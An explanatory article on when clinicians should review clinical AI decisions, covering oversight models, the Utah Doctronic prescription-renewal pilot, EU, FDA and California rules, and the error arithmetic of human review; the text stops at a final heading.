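# When should a human review the decisions of clinical AI?

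## What is human oversight of clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to support or carry out patient care. It reads scans, takes histories, suggests diagnoses, sorts patients by urgency and, in a few places, renews prescriptions. Human oversight is the work people do to keep this software from causing harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Because oversight is deliberate, a doctor who happens to notice a wrong output is overseeing the system only if someone gave her that job, along with enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it.

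Much of the vocabulary comes from engineering, including the phrase "clinician in the loop" (BMJ Future Health, 2026). A human is in the loop when the AI's output takes effect only after a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the AI acts by itself while people monitor it and can step in. A diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) makes the same distinction and adds "human out of the loop", where the AI acts with no human review. Usage varies, and *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) ties the on-the-loop arrangement to low-risk systems. This is awkward because the main disagreement is over which clinical tasks are low-risk enough for it.

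In case-by-case review, a clinician checks each AI output before it affects the patient. Clinical decision support is software that informs or recommends a decision, which a clinician then makes. Autonomous clinical AI makes or carries out a care decision without case-by-case review.

### One prescription, five kinds of oversight

Suppose a 41-year-old woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for three years, has no refills left, and asks an AI service to renew it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the company Doctronic signed in October 2025, sets out the steps. She opens an account, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software matches the name and dose, then checks for any newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that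 supplies pharmacy dispensing records. The AI then asks her in a chat why she takes the drug, whether it works, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, allergies, new illnesses or recent blood tests. It either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

Suppose that ten days ago a hospital doctor told her to stop lisinopril because her kidney function had dropped, but she did not take in the instruction. The dispensing record still shows an active prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that Surescripts records what pharmacies dispensed, while a full health record may also include creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), electrolytes, the trend in blood pressure, a recent pregnancy and the hospital's discharge notes. A careful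 reviewer of a lisinopril renewal would want all of these. The way people oversee the system determines who could catch the mistake.

In review before action, a form of human-in-the-loop oversight, a physician reviews the case before the prescription is renewed. Doctronic's plan requires this for the first 250 patients, and the pilot was still at this stage about three months after launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The physician assesses the history that the AI took, its check for drug interactions and its reasoning, and can refuse the renewal. But if she has only the chat and the dispensing record, she is missing the same hospital letter as the AI, and would have to call the patient or get the medical record.

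*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. The two can look alike on paper. Review becomes more ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or when the output is fluent, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, has the same effect. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary on what clinicians need for their judgment to protect patients, which is knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Medicine without AI does not always meet these conditions either. In primary care, clinicians covering for colleagues often clear refill requests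 from a queue with little individual review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

In one form of oversight, physicians review only the cases escalated to them. Under the Utah agreement, the software must escalate a case when it is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. The patient can also ask for a physician, and the pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued the renewal, can send it to one. For the woman on lisinopril, escalation depends on what she says in the chat. If she mentions her hospital stay, her case should reach a physician before she receives any tablets, but if she says nothing has changed, there is no conflicting information to trigger escalation and no physician reviews her case. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) compare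 this kind of overseer to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office.

When physicians review a sample of decisions afterwards, they don't rely on the AI to pick the cases. Doctronic plans for physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, and then 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The reviewer reads much the same log as a reviewer before action would, but by then the woman may have been taking lisinopril for weeks. The physician can still call her, but people mostly use the sample to learn about the system, and how much they learn depends on how common the fault is. Suppose the AI wrongly approves ten renewals in a month and physicians draw 5% of all renewals at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the ten is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With a 10% sample, it is about 65%. The reviewer then has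 to recognise the error. Reviewers will find a frequent fault soon enough, but they can miss a rare and dangerous one for months.

In live monitoring with power to stop, a person watches the AI as it works and can interrupt it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used this arrangement with AMIE, a Google system that took patients' histories by text chat before urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. A physician followed every chat over a shared screen and was told to step in for any of four reasons: an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, significant distress caused by the AI, potential for clinical harm, or the patient's request to end the session. Afterwards the same physician talked with the patient and corrected any errors. If a patient wrote "I was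 in hospital last week" in a prescription-renewal chat and the AI moved on regardless, a supervisor like this could stop the chat before the renewal was approved. This requires a physician's attention for the whole conversation, which may well take longer than renewing the prescription by hand, so the arrangement suits a trial better than a routine service.

Software can do some of the monitoring. Doctronic's plan includes automated real-time monitoring, with a language model that grades the chats. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help monitor devices on the market, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. Such checks may be useful, but they count as human oversight only if a person receives the alerts and can act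 on them.

Institutional audit examines a clinical AI's performance across all its cases rather than for a single patient. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist overrides one inaccurate report, while a clinical safety officer studies the pattern of false alarms and missed findings on a dashboard, and a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients. Designers may retrain a model that has drifted, and a compliance officer may force them to. Auditors can work in the hospital or far from it. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) divides governance among central bodies such as the FDA, the local health system and the treating clinician, and finds that a large share falls to the clinician.

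In Utah the company sends the state a monthly report with the numbers of renewals approved and denied, how often physicians agreed with the AI, complaints, and anonymized excerpts from a random sample of cases. The state can end the agreement at any time. The people who read those reports would not learn the woman's name and could not stop her prescription, but they can change the rules for later patients. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that for chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug, Doctronic should require a basic metabolic panel, a blood test that covers electrolytes and kidney function, within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90. A similar rule for lisinopril, requiring a recent test on file before the prescription is released, might have revealed her falling kidney function regardless of what she typed.

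Oversight can combine these arrangements. Under Doctronic's plan, escalation and monthly reporting continue throughout, while humans review decisions before action at first, then afterwards, and then only in a sample. Reducing human review in steps like this, as evidence of safe performance accumulates, is called staged autonomy.

### Narrow devices and general-purpose models

How much human oversight must accomplish depends on the AI system. IDx-DR is narrow in both its output and its intended use, which is the task, patients, users and setting for which a regulator has authorised a device. Its FDA indications-for-use form allows health-care providers to use version 2.3 with one camera, the Topcon NW400, to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves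 First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the device either refers the patient to an eye-care professional or gives a negative result with advice to rescreen in 12 months, and no clinician needs to interpret the image.

IDx-DR is therefore both narrow and autonomous. A broad system can work under close human supervision, as AMIE did. Breadth and autonomy are separate properties, though debates about review often treat them as one.

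A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can respond to almost any written request. AMIE ran on one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no additional training on medical material. Brodeur and colleagues used written instructions and a conversation in set phases to make it take patient histories. With other instructions, the same model can draft a discharge letter or explain a tenancy agreement. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA's discussion paper lists several features that distinguish devices of this kind: they may accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks and give varying outputs to similar inputs, and many use general-purpose models from outside companies that disclose varying amounts about how the models work. Performance can also change when developers alter the underlying model, the prompts or the guardrails, according to HLTH (2026).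 A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and the device maker may not control when the version changes.

All this makes it hard to set the limits of intended use. Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA division for imaging and software, attributed the problem to open-ended inputs and outputs at a meeting of the agency's advisory committee in November 2024, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In the renewal chat, for example, the woman on lisinopril types, "I get dizzy when I stand up, should I take half?" She is asking for a change of dose, which the Utah agreement doesn't permit, but her dizziness is also a possible side effect, which the AI has a duty to ask about. Patients can type anything, even though the agreement limits the software to a list of about 190 drugs and fixed lengths of supply. The software therefore has to classify her message as inside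 or outside the renewal task before it replies, and somebody would need to test that classification too.

Regulators have not set even this boundary for many tools. BMJ Future Health contrasts diagnostic AI in radiology, which regulators treat as a medical device, with the generative AI now used in primary care, which is often general-purpose and unregulated.

### Setting shift and new tasks

Generalisation is how well a model maintains its performance on cases, settings or tasks unlike those used to train and test it. It can fail in two distinct ways.

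A setting shift is a change in hospital, equipment, patients or disease frequency while the task stays the same. Replacing the Topcon NW400 camera used with IDx-DR is an example, because the device's task is still to detect whether a retina shows more than mild disease. A developer can test the device by photographing patients with the new camera, asking specialists to grade the images and comparing their grades with the device's output. This takes time and money, but how to run the test is well understood.

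The question of human oversight changes when a clinical AI takes on a new task. Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients with mental-health complaints from their study because AMIE had not been validated for psychiatric concerns in earlier simulated consultations. A person with a sore knee and a person with suicidal thoughts could use the same chat window, but a good history-taker would ask them different questions and worry about different dangers. An AI's score on knee complaints therefore doesn't measure how well it assesses suicide risk. An open-ended conversation can also move from one task to another in a single sentence, as when the woman renewing lisinopril adds that she has felt hopeless since she left hospital.

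It is not always clear whether two uses of a clinical AI are the same task. Doctronic's drug list gives two uses for lisinopril, high blood pressure and heart failure. One could call a renewal for heart failure the same task with sicker patients, or a different task involving the same pill. The choice determines whether a good record on blood pressure renewals counts at all as evidence about heart failure renewals.

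### The argument from unknown generalisation

One central argument for mandatory review starts from here. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. A test shows how a system performs on work like the work in the test.
2. A general-purpose system in clinical use will meet other work, and nobody can list all of it beforehand.
3. Nobody understands how these models generalise well enough to say how they will behave on that other work.
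4. A clinician who checks each output will catch the failures that result.

Therefore a clinician should check each output before it affects a patient.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is weak for a device like IDx-DR, as long as clinics keep to its authorised use. It is much stronger for a chat system, though a short drug list and a duty to escalate are meant to weaken it. The third can mean either that no theory explains why a model succeeds on one task and fails on another, or that nobody can predict the failures. The argument depends on the latter meaning. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials let them predict the effects, and testing might do the same for a model that nobody can explain.

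The fourth premise gets the least attention, though the argument depends heavily on it. It requires that review remove more errors than it adds, which is an empirical question, and that the clinician judge unfamiliar cases more safely than the AI. The second requirement depends on transfer, the carrying over of skill from one task or setting to another. A medical licence lets a physician take on cases unlike any in her examinations. Anyone who would check every output of a machine because its performance on new work is unproven has to explain why the same reason doesn't apply to every decision she makes.

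On-the-loop oversight works only if the AI recognises its own limits and escalates, as a good clinician calls a colleague when a case is beyond her expertise. Goodman and Morgan doubt that present AI does this reliably enough. They ask for more cautious systems and for research on how AI should hand a case to a doctor, but they do not conclude that a clinician must review everything.

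## What do laws and professional bodies require today?

Few laws require case-by-case review of clinical AI. The EU's AI Act and California's new statute mostly protect people's ability to question or overrule the software, and let hospitals and developers decide how often anyone does so. US device law treats a clinician's ability to review the software's output as one reason not to regulate the software. State rules on insurance denials are stricter, and some require a licensed person to make the decision. Professional bodies have published advice, but it has no legal force.

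### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. This includes most diagnostic software, but not the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers certify themselves.

Article 14 contains the duty of human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, in five paragraphs:

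1. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in any misuse that one could reasonably foresee.
3. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The developer can build them into the system, specify them for the user organisation (such as a hospital) to carry out, or do both.
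4. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The developer must make this possible "as appropriate and proportionate".
5. When a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities can be exempt.

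Under the fourth paragraph, a radiologist in charge of a hospital's AI for reading chest X-rays should know which findings the system tends to miss and what a score of 0.7 means. She should notice if it suddenly flags twice as many patients as last month. She must also be free to ignore a finding and have a way to switch the system off.

Biometric identification is the only use for which Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires people to confirm every output before anyone acts on it. On the article's plain wording, a hospital could comply with a human on the loop if that suits the risk. A device like IDx-DR could comply without a clinician reading each image, as long as trained staff can monitor it, disregard its results and stop it.

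Article 14 mainly requires developers to make human oversight possible. Article 26 then requires the hospital to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither duty applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. It did not change the wording of Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Under the original Act, the last rules would have started on 2 August 2027. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include triaging emergency patients, apply from 2 December 2027.

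Some parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, for instance, chatbots that talk to patients have had to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations must also support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before the Omnibus they had to ensure it. The EU's existing medical device rules continue to apply.

A device already on sale before August 2028 may be exempt from Article 14 for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for existing systems, and under Article 111 of the Act, the high-risk duties apply to such a system only once its design changes significantly. For software that developers update every few months, the length of the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

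The duty could also become narrower before it starts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows a new Article 2(13) that allows limits on the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products such as medical devices, where the product's own law gives equivalent or better protection. That range includes Article 14 but not the hospital's duty in Article 26. The Commission must specify the limits by 2 August 2027 and may not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The current medical device regulation has no article devoted to human oversight, so the Commission would have trouble justifying a complete exemption from Article 14 for devices.

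The Omnibus gave machinery makers a bigger concession by moving their products to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into machinery law. Medical devices could still go in a similar direction, since a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law their primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). A developer planning for 2028 therefore doesn't yet know the final list of duties, although the date is set.

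### The FDA's test for decision support

Congress set the US test in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removes some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it reads the test in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. The statute is binding, but the guidance is not. Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

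1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health-care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

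IDx-DR fails the first criterion because it analyses retinal images. Software that recommends treatment directly to patients fails the third, although the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules against some low-risk products.

Suppose instead that the woman who takes lisinopril asks her usual clinic for a renewal, and software reads her chart and suggests that a physician renew the drug. This software could meet all four criteria. The FDA recommends that the developer satisfy the independent-review criterion by describing the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, the method and data behind it, and the results of validation studies. The output should also identify anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. In this case, it could note that the chart contains no recent kidney test, which might prompt the physician to order one before renewing the drug.

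The FDA does not think that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also expects time pressure to increase automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the software did not prompt her.

The guidance illustrates the limit with pairs of examples. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate the same software if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software can recommend a care pathway for chronic low back pain without FDA enforcement, but not for acute back pain after an injury. The examples also show that the FDA will not enforce device rules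 against software that gives only one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical. The revised guidance moves urgency from the third criterion, where it was in the 2022 version, to the fourth, but Covington sees little change in the agency's overall approach.

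The independent-review criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a clinician who accepts every suggestion unread does not breach it. If software meets all four criteria, the FDA does not assess it before sale, and the clinician's opportunity to check replaces the regulator's own check. This arrangement is sensible only if clinicians use the opportunity and are good at spotting errors.

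Software that fails the test is a device, which the FDA can still authorise to work without a clinician reading each result, as it did with IDx-DR. Federal device law therefore contains no general requirement for case-by-case review.

Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address, although the FDA does mention AI techniques among the methods a developer might describe. The gap matters most for large language models, because they can produce a plausible explanation for almost any recommendation, and the guidance doesn't settle whether such an explanation counts as the recommendation's basis. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asks for comments and sets no rules.

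### California's AB 1979

US states license doctors and decide who may practise medicine. In California, only a licensed human may practise, and AI may not diagnose or treat patients, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (May 2026). AB 1979, signed on 30 September 2026, adds duties for health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices from 1 January 2027.

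The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires these organisations to take "reasonable steps" to protect clinicians' independence. Whenever clinical decision support informs a patient's care, a licensed provider must retain "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Decision support covers any AI prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis that aids a decision about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A hospital would probably violate this duty if it disciplined nurses for departing from an AI's sepsis warnings, but it might comply if nurses were free to disagree, even if they rarely did.

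The law also bars these organisations from using AI to direct or supervise unlicensed staff in clinical work that legally requires a licence, and from letting AI perform such work independently. Trainees may still use AI as part of a supervised course. The law does not apply to automated documentation and messages that involve no professional judgment, such as appointment reminders.

Under the second ban, a California clinic could not let an AI renew the woman's lisinopril by itself, because prescribing requires a licence. The clinic could still let an AI prepare the renewal for a physician to approve. Utah waived some of its rules so that Doctronic could try letting an AI renew prescriptions by itself.

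The new California section contains no exemption for devices, such as IDx-DR, that the FDA has authorised to work without a clinician's interpretation. Whether a clinic may keep using IDx-DR this way depends on whether the screening result is a clinical function that state law reserves for licensed people. The statute does not specify this, and federal law might limit how far California can restrict an authorised device.

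Earlier versions of the bill were stricter about ordinary decision support. The March version banned AI for any activity that required a licensed professional's judgment, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). By 9 April, the ban covered only tasks in which AI would replace that judgment, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). After strong opposition, legislators replaced the ban on 23 April with a rule that no clinical decision could be "based solely" on the output of decision support. That version also required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgment "when reviewing and approving" a decision based on that output.

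This was close to mandatory case-by-case review. It covered patient assessments, advice to families and handovers between professionals. The Medical Board's May analysis lists civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

The summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show how the requirement weakened. Legislators first replaced the duty to exercise judgment with a duty to preserve the ability to exercise it. They then deleted the "based solely" rule and the words about reviewing and approving, and asked only for reasonable steps. The July version that the board examined in its August *Legislative Analysis* (2026) already had these changes and a new ban on AI performing licensed functions independently. The final law is therefore weaker than the April version where a clinician uses AI as an aid, but more explicit about AI that acts alone. The final text omits the $2,500 penalty. Licensing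 boards can discipline their members and seek court orders to stop unlicensed practice.

The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Opponents in May included the California Medical Association, the health system Kaiser Permanente and the records company Epic, though some were willing to drop their opposition if legislators amended the bill. The medical association was no longer on the board's August list of opponents, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* gives that association's final position as "Neutral as Amended". The bill's author, Assembly member Mia Bonta, argued that having a human in the loop "is not a panacea", because biased AI can mislead the clinicians who use it.

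Another California law, AB 3030 from 2024, requires messages written by generative AI about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt. This gives clinics a reason to record that a provider reviewed a message, whether or not the provider read it closely.

### Human reviewers for insurance denials

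Some states require a human to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026) also cites rules on insurance denials in Washington (SB 5395) and Utah (SB 319).

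SB 1120 leaves insurers free to automate approvals. This makes sense for insurance, where a wrong denial can deprive a patient of treatment and a wrong approval mostly costs money. The same rule would not work for prescription renewals, because a wrong approval can injure the patient, as in the lisinopril case, and a wrong refusal can leave her without a drug she needs. Legislators copying the insurance model would have to work out which error is more dangerous for each clinical task.

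### Recommendations and professional guidance

In the UK, a commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, has made 44 recommendations on AI in health care. They include supervised trial use of new models. Such trials could be the first step of staged autonomy, because a health service would see how a model performs on its own patients while people still watch it. But the recommendations create no duties unless the government or the MHRA acts on them, and existing UK device law applies in the meantime.

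The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance for US hospitals in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up governance for AI, protect patients' privacy and data, assess risk and bias, train staff, monitor quality and report safety events confidentially. Most of this is institutional audit rather than review of individual decisions, so a hospital could follow the guidance closely and still let some AI outputs take effect without a clinician's approval.

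The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, adopted policies on AI in June 2026. These guide the AMA's advocacy and do not bind doctors or hospitals. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted recommendations on how its member boards should govern AI in clinical care. These are not binding either, but they may have more practical effect because those boards can discipline doctors.

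Professional guidance can also gain legal weight indirectly. California courts judge a physician's care by what reasonably careful physicians would do in similar circumstances. If most physicians came to follow a professional body's advice on checking AI, a physician who ignored it could have more difficulty defending her care.

### What counts as a review

The EU's AI Act, the FDA guidance and AB 1979 set no minimum time for a review. Suppose a clinic gives a physician one hour to approve 200 prescription renewals prepared by an AI, or 18 seconds for each. Because she is licensed, sees the reasons for every recommendation and can reject any of them, the clinic could argue that she retains the ability to exercise independent judgment. The medical board could reply that a clinic with this schedule has not taken reasonable steps, but AB 1979 gives it no figure to rely on. The FDA guidance deals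 with urgent decisions, and a heavy workload does not make a renewal urgent if it can wait until next week. The AI Act requires oversight to match the risk, which gives a regulator more room to object, at least for dangerous drugs.

The AI Act is the most detailed about what the reviewer must know. It covers the system's abilities and limits, the meaning of its output and the danger of automation bias. The FDA also wants the reviewer to see what is missing from the patient's data. AB 1979 requires the reviewer to have a licence and the right scope of practice, but no particular knowledge of the AI.

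None of these AI rules guarantees that the reviewer has the patient's full record, including documents such as the hospital letter in the lisinopril case. Ordinary medical law may do more to ensure this. California requires an appropriate examination before a physician prescribes, though the examination can be remote and without a live conversation if that meets the standard of care.

These texts also do not address whether a clinician may approve AI outputs in batches, for example by selecting forty routine renewals and signing them with one click. The April wording of California's AB 1979, later deleted, would have made this difficult because it required independent judgment when a professional reviewed and approved a clinical decision. Under the final wording, a clinic could argue that the physician used her judgment when she decided which renewals were routine. A critic could answer that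 if she opened none of the forty records, the AI in effect renewed the prescriptions independently, which the law prohibits. AB 1979 does not define "independently", so medical boards or courts may have to decide.

A physician who signs a batch of renewals may also take on much of the blame if one of them injures a patient. CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) describes a California bill, debated on 31 August 2026, that would limit this. Under the bill, developers and organisations that deploy decision support could not escape liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software broke the causal link between their conduct and the harm.

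## Does a clinician's review reduce errors or add them?

A clinician's review can reduce errors or add them. A physician who checks an AI's prescription renewals will correct some wrong decisions and occasionally change a right one to a wrong one. Whether her review reduces errors overall depends on how often the AI errs and how well she can tell its right decisions from its wrong ones.

### The arithmetic of review

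Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false-override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. The errors left after review are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore reduces errors only when ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

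Suppose the physician corrects half of the AI's mistakes and wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions. If the AI errs in 10% of 1,000 renewals, she corrects 50 of the 100 mistakes and wrongly changes 27 of the 900 correct decisions, so her review lowers the error rate from 10% to 7.7%. If developers then reduce the AI's error rate to 2%, she corrects 10 of the 20 mistakes but wrongly changes about 29 of the 980 correct decisions, so her review raises the error rate from 2% to 3.9%. Her review now adds errors, even though she is just as skilled as before, because the AI makes fewer mistakes for her to correct and she still wrongly changes 3% of a slightly larger number of correct decisions.

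| AI error rate | Errors per 1,000 before review | Mistakes corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 28.5 | 53.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29.4 | 39.4 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 30.5 |

Review breaks even when the AI's error rate is e = f/(c + f), where c is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects and f is the share of its correct outputs that she makes wrong. For this physician, the break-even rate is about 5.7%. If the AI errs in only 0.1% of cases, even a reviewer who corrects every error will add more errors than she removes unless she makes fewer than about one in 1,000 correct outputs wrong.

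The table holds the catch rate c and the false-override rate f fixed as the AI improves, but real reviewers' rates would probably change. The AI's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower c, and automation bias may lower it further. Reviewers may also override a trusted system less often, which would lower f. If a physician approves everything, both rates are zero, and her review takes time without changing the AI's error rate.

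A reviewer can help even if she is less accurate than the AI. Suppose the AI errs in 5% of cases and she would err in 10% deciding alone. If she overrides the AI only when she has strong evidence, such as a hospital letter, she might correct 30% of its mistakes and wrongly change 0.5% of its correct outputs. The final error rate would be about 4%, lower than either would have alone.

#### Weighting errors by harm

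An error count gives a fatal prescription the same weight as a late one, so the comparison should weight errors by their average harm. Review reduces harm when ec × (average harm prevented by a correction) exceeds (1 − e)f × (average harm caused by a wrong override), where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and f is the share of its correct decisions that the clinician wrongly overrides.

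In the 2% example, the physician corrects 10 mistakes and introduces about 29. Suppose each mistake she corrects would have given lisinopril to someone whose kidneys are failing, which we count as 10 units of harm, and each wrong override delays a routine renewal by a few days, which we count as 1. Her review then prevents 100 units of harm and causes 29, so it reduces total harm even though it nearly doubles the number of errors.

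At the 10% error rate, the clinician's review can reduce errors but increase harm. The 50 mistakes she corrects might be trivial, such as a 60-day supply where 90 days was right, and score 1 each for harm. Her 27 wrong overrides might leave people without a drug they need and score 3 each. She would then prevent 50 units of harm and cause 81.

The benefit of a clinician's review depends on how much harm the mistakes she catches would have done. If the AI's most dangerous mistakes come from a missing hospital letter that she hasn't seen either, their severity is no reason to have her review the case.

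The number of errors also depends on which cases the physician reviews. Suppose the AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and 15 of them are among 100 cases that it flags as uncertain. If the same physician reviews only those 100, about 15 errors remain, compared with 20 if she reviews nothing and 39 if she reviews everything. This benefit depends on the AI flagging the right cases, and Goodman and Morgan doubt that present systems do this reliably.

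### Experiments on people working with AI

Few researchers report catch rates and false-override rates. Most compare the scores of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The relevant comparison for mandatory review is people working with AI against AI alone, because without review the AI's output would stand.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone or AI alone.

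The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat the people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. The second result is the main evidence for the claim that reviewers will make good AI worse.

Two experiments in the meta-analysis illustrate how this happens. Both had the same design, drew participants from the same pool, and used an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's predictions, so they would have done better to accept every prediction. In the other, participants classified photographs of birds and scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

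The AI's error rate was 27% in both experiments, so the difference must come from how people used its predictions. In the bird experiment, people cut errors from 27% to 10%, so they corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. In the hotel review experiment, they changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

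People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so the evidence is relevant to human-in-the-loop review. But the participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors, and most of the AI predates current language models. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average doesn't reliably predict what would happen in a particular clinic.

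The same team has since built a version that covers only generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. AI agents found and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. Still, the pattern was the same as in the earlier analysis, and most of the studies were new.

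Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies in 2025 and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes the review's finding that the teams did not outperform medical AI alone. This doesn't show that clinicians made the AI's results worse, but if a team only matches the AI, there is no reason to pay for review.

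### Physicians and language models on written cases

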